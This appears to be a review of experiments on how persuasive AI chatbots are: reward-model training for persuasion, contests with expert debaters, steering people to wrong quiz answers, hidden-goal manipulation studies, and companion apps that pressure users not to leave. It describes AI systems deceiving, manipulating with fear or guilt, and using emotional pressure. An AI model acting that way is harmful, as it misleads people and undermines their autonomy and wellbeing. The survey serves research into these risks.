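The team tried two ways of training a model to persuade. In one, they fine-tuned it to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. In the other, they used a reward model, a second language model that predicts how far a reply will shift the person's opinion. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had recorded how people's opinions changed. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

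Imitation made no measurable difference. Two open Llama models achieved 7.3 points without the reward model, and using it to choose replies added 2.3. The commercial models achieved 9.8 without it and gained only 0.6, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less from one another. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small model without the cooperation of the company that made it.

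Model size mattered less for persuasiveness than post-training did. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points.

The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. Of the eight prompts the team wrote, the best told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than this plain prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences without judging them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that both may work better for humans than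 for a chatbot.

Personal data added only 0.4 points on average to the models' persuasive effect, and never more than 1. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and others had also learned from details such as age, gender and party. The result goes against a common fear that AI will influence elections by finding the one argument that works on each voter. But the comparison only measures the value of knowing things about a person in advance, because models with and without this data also responded to what people revealed as they talked.

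### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The fact-based prompt led the models to make more checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, made more than 25 per conversation with that prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change.

The additional claims were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues had a web-searching model rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For GPT-4o, 78% were accurate under other prompts, but only 62% under the fact-based one. The more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the other, and selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

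Falsehoods did not persuade better than facts, however. When the team told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of asking for so many claims. Training models to imitate successful dialogues raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion unchanged, so not every kind of training involves the same trade-off.

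The team also estimated the effect of a system that combined the most persuasive options for model, prompt, training and personal data. It would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

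### Contests with human experts

Older comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Many of the human persuaders in these studies were also online workers with little reason to try hard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders more reason to try, and the best could win £1,000. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants chatted with either a model or a human without being told which.

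The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, which the debaters chose. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
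|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

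The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The team also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the best of them, a coached debater, moved opinion 4 points less than the AI.

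During coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their 1-point improvement could have been due to chance.

### Slowing the AI down

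The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept it to about 55 words. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and tied with the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

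Restricting the AI to shorter messages mainly reduced how much it said. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings afterwards dropped most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each, while ratings for feeling understood fell by about 7. If the AI's lead had come from better word choice or endless patience, much of it should have survived in shorter messages. Nor did the loss come from people getting bored and leaving, since they talked to the restricted AI for about as many exchanges as to the unrestricted one.

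Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

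The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restriction changed speed, length and content together. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five. The restricted AI made 12 and only tied with them, though it should have won if the number of claims were all that mattered. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, perhaps because people choose their claims more carefully than a model does. The quantity of information is a good explanation of why the unrestricted AI beat the experts, but it does not account for everything that makes someone persuasive.

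It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. This last possibility is the most troubling, because a model could then persuade people by making more claims than they can check.

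### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Most political questions have no verifiable answer, so a change of opinion could be an improvement or a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) instead used a quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

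People who worked alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 62% for paid human persuaders. Claude was therefore better than the humans at both helping and misleading. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was clearly better than humans only at misleading. That comparison is weaker because the second study had no human persuaders, so DeepSeek was compared with those from the first.

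Liu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the AI succeeded because it sounded certain. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words persuaded more people. When the analysis considered several features of the messages together, the use of these words still helped to explain Claude's lead, while the number of words did not. This does not explain the contests with experts, where the AI used fewer of these words than the humans did and still won. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where people are choosing between two answers and have little time for a long argument. But the quiz study found the pattern only by analysing the chats afterwards, whereas the test of the restricted AI changed what the AI could do and measured the result.

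At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with every question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%, while there was no such drop for human persuaders.

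People can therefore learn to distrust an AI, but only if they catch it saying something false. In the political conversations with experts and AI, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### Signatures and donations

Signing a petition takes more effort than moving a slider to report an opinion after a conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points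 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. On its own, this is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. The experiments could easily have missed a real link, because they had only 15 and eight conditions, and all eight strategies in the second had similar effects on signing.

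Telling the AI to give facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it came last of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies added 23.7. This may be because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. People who already agree with a petition need a reason to sign it now, rather than another argument for it. The explanation that AI persuades by providing information therefore applies to changing opinions and should not be extended to action.

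In the last experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

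The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. The experiment didn't compare this with any other approach, so we can't tell whether the facts made the difference. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces. The result is good evidence that an AI can raise more than professionals in a text chat, but it might not hold on a doorstep.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

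A technology that wins arguments by producing facts on demand should be good at correcting false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the best-known attempt at this, also in *Science*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, on subjects ranging from faked moon landings to vaccines, then discussed it with a chatbot whose task was to change their minds. Their belief fell and was still lower two months later. Conspiracy theories are hard for a person to rebut because a believer may know dozens of details that the other person has never heard of, but a language model is likely to have an answer for most of them.

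Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether this ability spreads or reduces such beliefs depends on who chooses the model's goal and whether anyone checks its claims.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that this kind of experiment is too narrow. Most studies ask for an opinion before and after one conversation and treat the difference as persuasion. Communication researchers use the word for a longer process that includes what people go on to do and where they look for information afterwards. Averaging the results also hides differences in how people interpret the chatbot. One person may see it as an expert that has read everything, and another as a company's mouthpiece.

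Wardle and colleagues take their evidence from the published transcripts of the 2024 study. Participants who were most invested in a theory often resisted, some by treating the chatbot as a naive person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Such people may leave the conversation more convinced than before, which Wardle and colleagues count among the risks of this research.

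The main finding still holds despite this criticism, because random assignment gives a fair estimate of the average effect whatever participants think of the chatbot, and a handful of quotations cannot show how many people became more entrenched. But the average is less useful to a health service that wants to use such a chatbot, because the people the service most needs to reach may respond least. The complaint about short-term measurement is also somewhat weaker now that researchers have begun to contact participants again months later.

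### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the contests with experts again, and 2,782 of those from the political experiments rated the same questions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

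A shift of 1.9 points ten months after a single chat is small but surprising. It also makes it unlikely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for so long. How much the fading matters depends on the purpose. A charity keeps a donation even if the effect on the donor fades, but a political campaign needs the effect to last until people vote, or it has to talk to them again.

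### Paid participants and real audiences

People in these experiments were paid to talk to a stranger about politics. Outside a study, they can end the conversation, which is a serious objection to applying the results to elections. Real donations and signatures answer only part of this objection, because they show that people will do more than report a new opinion but not that anyone would have listened without payment. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a small sacrifice.

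Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages 100,000 voters and 2% of them hold a full conversation with it. A 13-point shift among those 2,000 people averages 0.26 points across all 100,000. If 14% of the shift remains after ten months, as in the follow-up, the average falls to about 0.04 points. Here, doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot would raise the average as much as doubling its persuasiveness, and is probably easier. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences, but the effect on an election also depends on how many voters have those conversations.

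The objection is much weaker for general-purpose chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. If a developer made such a chatbot favour one side, it would not need to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility when they point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

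It is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. Regular use could renew an effect before it fades. It could also give people more chances to catch the chatbot in a mistake, and in the quiz, catching one mistake made participants more sceptical of everything it said next.

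## Whether warmth and emotional appeals make AI more persuasive

A friendly manner and emotional appeals seem to add little to an AI system's persuasiveness, and they sometimes reduce it. There is less evidence for this than for the persuasive effect of information, because few experiments change only the emotional side of a conversation. Several compare a system with a hidden goal to one without, which measures the effect of the goal rather than the emotion.

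Emotional skill could help a persuader in four ways. It could win the listener's trust, so that she accepts weak arguments. It could stir up a feeling that makes her more likely to agree, as the heating assistant did by bringing up the baby. It could reveal the right moment to ask, since a frightened person may agree to something she would refuse the next day. And it could lower resistance, because people argue less with someone they don't suspect of trying to persuade them.

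### A friendly assistant that disagrees with the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is the most direct test of warmth. In its fictional scenario, the city of Harborview faces worsening floods and is considering a system of automatic barriers. Experts have listed the risks and recommend setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. The study asked 407 people in the UK whether they would approve setting this money aside and how confident they were in the experts, from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

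The assistant used the same pre-written counterarguments with everyone, and only the presentation changed. About 100 people talked to each of four versions: plain, warm, tailored, and both warm and tailored. The warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored version said it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then drew analogies from them.

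The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. The version with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap small enough to be chance. If the two losses had added up, the gap would have been about 14 points.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Emojis may make an assistant look less competent in a formal setting. The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, and irrelevant detail can weaken an argument. But the version with both features also had the emojis and extra words, and it lost little. To explain that result, they suggest that personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. This could explain why tailoring hurt only the neutral assistant, but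 not why warmth hurt only the untailored one.

The losses are uncertain. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20, but the estimates for warmth and tailoring were both about 0.15. Studies too small to detect an effect reliably tend to exaggerate it when they do find it. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect by itself when the analysis also controlled for the length and readability of the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that praise and emojis don't help than that they do harm.

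Participants' decisions also varied less between the four versions than their confidence did. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. No group reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some of the switching may come from asking people twice. But that would not explain why so many more moved away from the experts than towards them.

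Other research gives little reason to expect more from tailoring. In a further experiment on voters, Lin and colleagues added a group that received untailored answers, and it did not differ significantly from the group that received tailored ones. Tailoring had looked like the most effective strategy in their earlier experiments, which had no such group. Yazan and colleagues also point out that every persuasive conversation in Costello's work on conspiracy theories was tailored, so it cannot show what tailoring added.

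The assistant in this experiment used a warm tone but did not have to notice what participants felt, and a flood budget gave them little to be upset about. An assistant that recognised a participant's worry and answered it well might have been more persuasive.

### Whether warmth creates trust, and trust persuades

The trust explanation requires that emotional skill raises trust and that trust makes people easier to persuade. In the flood experiment, participants noticed the warmth and the tailoring, but neither measurably raised their trust in the assistant. This may be because language models are friendly by default. Participants rated even the neutral versions 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the praise and emojis may have added little.

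In the experiment, participants who thought the assistant competent lost more confidence in the experts. Among participants who judged it equally competent, those with more emotional trust, which roughly means feeling comfortable about relying on it, lost less. So seeming to know its subject may make an assistant more persuasive than being liked does. However, participants answered the trust questions after the chat, so some may have judged the assistant competent because it had already convinced them.

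In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) measured how much 770 Italian adults trusted language models before they talked to one. Each person then had four weekly ten-exchange conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, always with the same model: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral. Trust in language models was the best predictor of how much people said a conversation had changed their views.

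People's convictions were much more stable than these reports suggest. Those who began strongly convinced of their own arguments mostly remained so for all four weeks. Someone can find a chatbot's argument impressive without changing their opinion, and people who trust AI may be quicker to say that it influenced them. The study therefore links trust to feeling influenced, but not to a lasting change of belief.

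Carrillo and colleagues also name emotional appeals as a route to persuasion, but their evidence is weaker. They used software to score the emotional tone of the messages afterwards, rather than varying how emotional the models were, and the scores for the models' language ranked low among the predictors. The pattern is also hard to interpret as charm. In conversations with OpenAI's model, for example, people reported more opinion change when the model's text expressed more disgust.

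The data don't support the "only" in the title either. There was no comparison group without the conversations, so it's unknown how far convictions would have drifted anyway. In the first three rounds, participants could also choose ready-made challenges, such as asking the model whether it was sure, which may have made them more sceptical than ordinary users.

### What emotional tactics add to a hidden goal

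Findings about emotional appeals differ between human persuaders and language models. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024) cites older research that found emotional appeals to be the most effective persuasive strategy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites newer studies in which language models seemed less persuasive when prompted for emotional messages than for logical ones. This may be because models have a greater advantage over people in supplying arguments than in stirring emotion.

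In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of psychological tactics on 233 people. Participants considered either purchases or personal difficulties such as conflicts. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful responses to personal difficulties were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

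Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and tried to help them. The second had the hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a set of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Decision | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
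|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Personal difficulties | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

For purchases, the abstract reports 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal, which differ slightly from the results section figures used here. With either set of figures, the hidden goal had a large effect and the tactics added nothing to the rate of harmful switches.

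These gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice, because the neutral assistant moved many people to the best option. They don't show how people would have chosen alone. With only about 40 people for each assistant and type of decision, the study could have missed an added effect of ten percentage points from the tactics. The ratings for purchases showed a hint of such an effect, as the assistant with tactics shifted preferences further from the neutral group's than the assistant with only the hidden goal did. For personal difficulties, the assistant with only the hidden goal shifted preferences further.

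In personal scenarios, 46% of replies from the assistant with tactics tried to make the user feel good, while 5% used guilt. In purchase scenarios, it relied less on pleasant feelings (30%) and more on diverting attention (23%) and justifications (16%). The assistant therefore adapted its emotional approach to the situation, but this did not lead more people to harmful choices.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

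Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. A third of the participants read the one-sided cards. The rest talked to a model with a covert goal. Its instructions were either to avoid deception and misinformation or to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception.

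Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. In the policy studies, participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, one more effective and one with fewer risks, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. Participants learned only afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

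The next table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially leaned against the option that the model or cards promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
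| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. In health, the version with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing minds and worse at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy studies. The health cards were also a stronger comparison. They appeared as reviews from a focus group and changed minds more often than the cards in the other two domains.

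People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or paying for a trial, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. But these comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, so they don't show whether the AI itself had more influence in one country than in another.

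### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to check every reply for manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Despite this gap, similar shares of opponents changed sides, 49% with the instructions and 46% with only the covert goal, and the difference could be due to chance.

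In finance and health, however, the model with the instructions did significantly better on some measures of belief, though never on commitments to act. It also did at least as well as the other version on all 12 outcomes measured, which suggests a small advantage that single comparisons often miss. Emotional pressure might not explain that advantage, because the other version had also been told not to deceive people.

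The number of cues failed to predict success partly because it gave equal weight to cues associated with opposite results. People changed their beliefs less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more when the model attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

These are only correlations. The model may have used appeals to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it had helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

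Labelling errors could also hide a real relationship. The labelling model labelled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Random labelling errors make any link between manipulation and success look weaker than it is.

The model also made ordinary arguments in both versions. If those arguments did most of the persuading, extra manipulation would have had little further effect. A safety test that counts manipulative phrases therefore can't replace one that measures the effects on people.

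### Lowering resistance and choosing the moment

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some raised the possibility themselves. In purchase decisions, none of the participants with the neutral assistant did so, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had a hidden goal and 29% of those whose assistant had a hidden goal and used tactics to pursue it. For personal difficulties, the shares were 2.5%, 8% and 10%. Tactics meant to lower suspicion seem to have made some participants more suspicious, at least when money was involved.

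Participants' suspicion did not reduce harmful choices overall. It may have come too late, or the tactics may have persuaded some people while making others suspicious. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

People may follow a chatbot's advice even when they are told about a conflict of interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the better deal was not immediately obvious, and participants earned more for choosing well. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and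 disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive had less influence.

If people follow a chatbot they know has something to sell, a persuader gains less from hiding the motive behind charm. A more explicit warning may work better than a disclosure of interest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and a more specific version that also included the answer the AI had been instructed to promote. Customers have to infer from a bank's disclosure that the advice may be slanted, whereas the specific warning states this and the direction of the slant.

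None of these experiments tested timing by making the same request at a good moment and a bad one. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made them vulnerable to distress, which protected participants but removed many of those for whom timing might matter most. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users learned to target the vulnerable ones, but these experiments don't show how much more a model could influence a real person at a bad moment.

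### Who is easier to persuade

The studies disagree about which people are more susceptible. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, people who reported more opinion change tended to be more trusting of AI, more agreeable and more extraverted. They also tended to enjoy demanding thinking more, which is some evidence against the idea that careful thinkers are harder to persuade. In the flood experiment, agreeable people were less likely to follow the assistant. Agreeable people may go along with whoever seems to be in charge, which would be the chatbot in Carrillo and colleagues' study and the experts in the flood experiment, but neither team tested this.

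Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices about purchases. So did unemployed people and those who trusted AI more, but those links could be due to chance. In the flood experiment, people who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less competent, yet they followed it more often. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its advice.

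Even in the study with the most detailed profiles, the traits and conversational features that Carrillo and colleagues measured accounted for only 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing for all stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%. Some people were therefore consistently easier to influence than others, but mostly for reasons that the questionnaires did not capture. This may be part of why giving a model personal data in advance helps it so little.

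### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams changed different things. Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's manner and found little benefit. Sabour and colleagues, and Greubel and colleagues, varied the assistant's goal and found large effects. These results are compatible, because an assistant with no special charm can still strongly influence people who rely on its advice.

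There is some direct evidence that the kind of decision also matters. In Sabour's experiment, harmful switches were more common for purchases than for personal difficulties (49% against 32% across all three assistants), and Gemini also had the most influence in finance. People may regard a chatbot as a better judge of funds than of their own relationships. But the tasks also differed in their options, materials and stakes, so the experiments don't isolate the reason.

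The effect of warmth may also depend on the kind of decision. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which cold but competent speakers persuaded people who wanted an accurate answer, and a study in which people who found a chatbot warmer donated more to charity. Setting a flood budget calls for accuracy, unlike donating, which is a favour. In earlier work by the same team, warmth made people accept an AI's answers mainly when those people were uncertain. Participants in the flood experiment had nothing to lose from a mistake, so uncertainty may have mattered little. An experiment could test whether the kind of decision matters by using the same warm and plain assistants for both budget decisions and donation requests.

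The evidence for differences between listeners is only correlational. Whether the number of conversations matters is also unknown, because everyone in the Italian study had four. Four chats with an assigned model are also a poor test of what happens over months with a chatbot that someone has chosen and grown attached to.

Yazan, Carrillo, Sabour, Akbulut and their colleagues studied only text conversations. The target of a typed guilt trip can reread it and take offence, and a typed "I'm worried about you" has no tone of voice. Speech might make the same appeal more convincing, or make an insincere one easier to detect. Akbulut and colleagues leave audio and video to future research, so their weak results for fear and guilt may not apply to phone calls.

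## Influence through attachment to a chatbot

People who talk to a friendly chatbot every weekday for a month become somewhat more attached to it than people who talk to a cold one, but their wellbeing is no better. Some companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants, also put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. It is less clear whether attachment makes people follow a chatbot's advice or spend money, because researchers have measured attachment more often than its effect on decisions.

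### What changes when the conversations repeat

In a single conversation, a chatbot starts with no information about the user, and the user loses little by leaving. Over weeks, the chatbot can store what the user has disclosed and bring it up again, and the user learns to expect comfort. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a companion is available at any hour for little or no money, and that users need not worry about annoying it. Leaving then becomes emotionally harder, because the user gives up a source of comfort and may feel that they are letting someone down.

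In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after they had confided in a companion and received its support. When a companion seemed not to be listening, one user told it they were "completely heartbroken". Another felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", which suggests that isolation can come before dependence as well as after it.

Memory may matter less than one would expect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind study, asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh each day. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three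 groups. They also became readier to take its advice and disclosed more, and memory sped up disclosure slightly. Every group talked to an AI, so part of the change may have come from getting used to the study.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

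Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, the wellbeing app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which lowers the overall average to 31%. The simulated user had exchanged only a few messages, so the manipulation seems to be default behaviour rather than a response to a long relationship.

The team then ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans beforehand) with 3,300 US adults in total. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies, and what people did after Jessie used it.

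| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages per person | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Suggesting that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
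| Acting out physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The hint worked best. Jessie's version was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It accounts for the reported rise of up to 14-fold in messages sent after goodbye, and people stayed about six times as long. Both multiples are large partly because people who received an ordinary farewell left almost immediately. Even with the hint, people stayed for less than two minutes on average.

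After the chat, participants rated their curiosity, anger, enjoyment and guilt. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. These explanations are less certain than the effect, because people rated their feelings afterwards and those who had stayed may have remembered being more curious than they were.

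Politeness also mattered. The team read 250 conversations in which people had answered a chatbot's manipulative farewell, and 43% replied politely, even though three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

In the final experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company legally liable. Coercive and needy messages had the strongest effects. The experiment measured how people felt and what they expected to do, not whether a company actually lost customers or court cases. These reactions may not deter a company from using the hint, which kept people longest and drew negative reactions from only 4% of those who replied to it, compared with 33% for acting out restraint.

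Jessie was a stranger to the participants, so the experiment measured the effect of pressure on people who had no attachment to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that guilt requires a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore, though they might also have grown used to disregarding it.

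### Adjusting how strongly a model seeks a relationship

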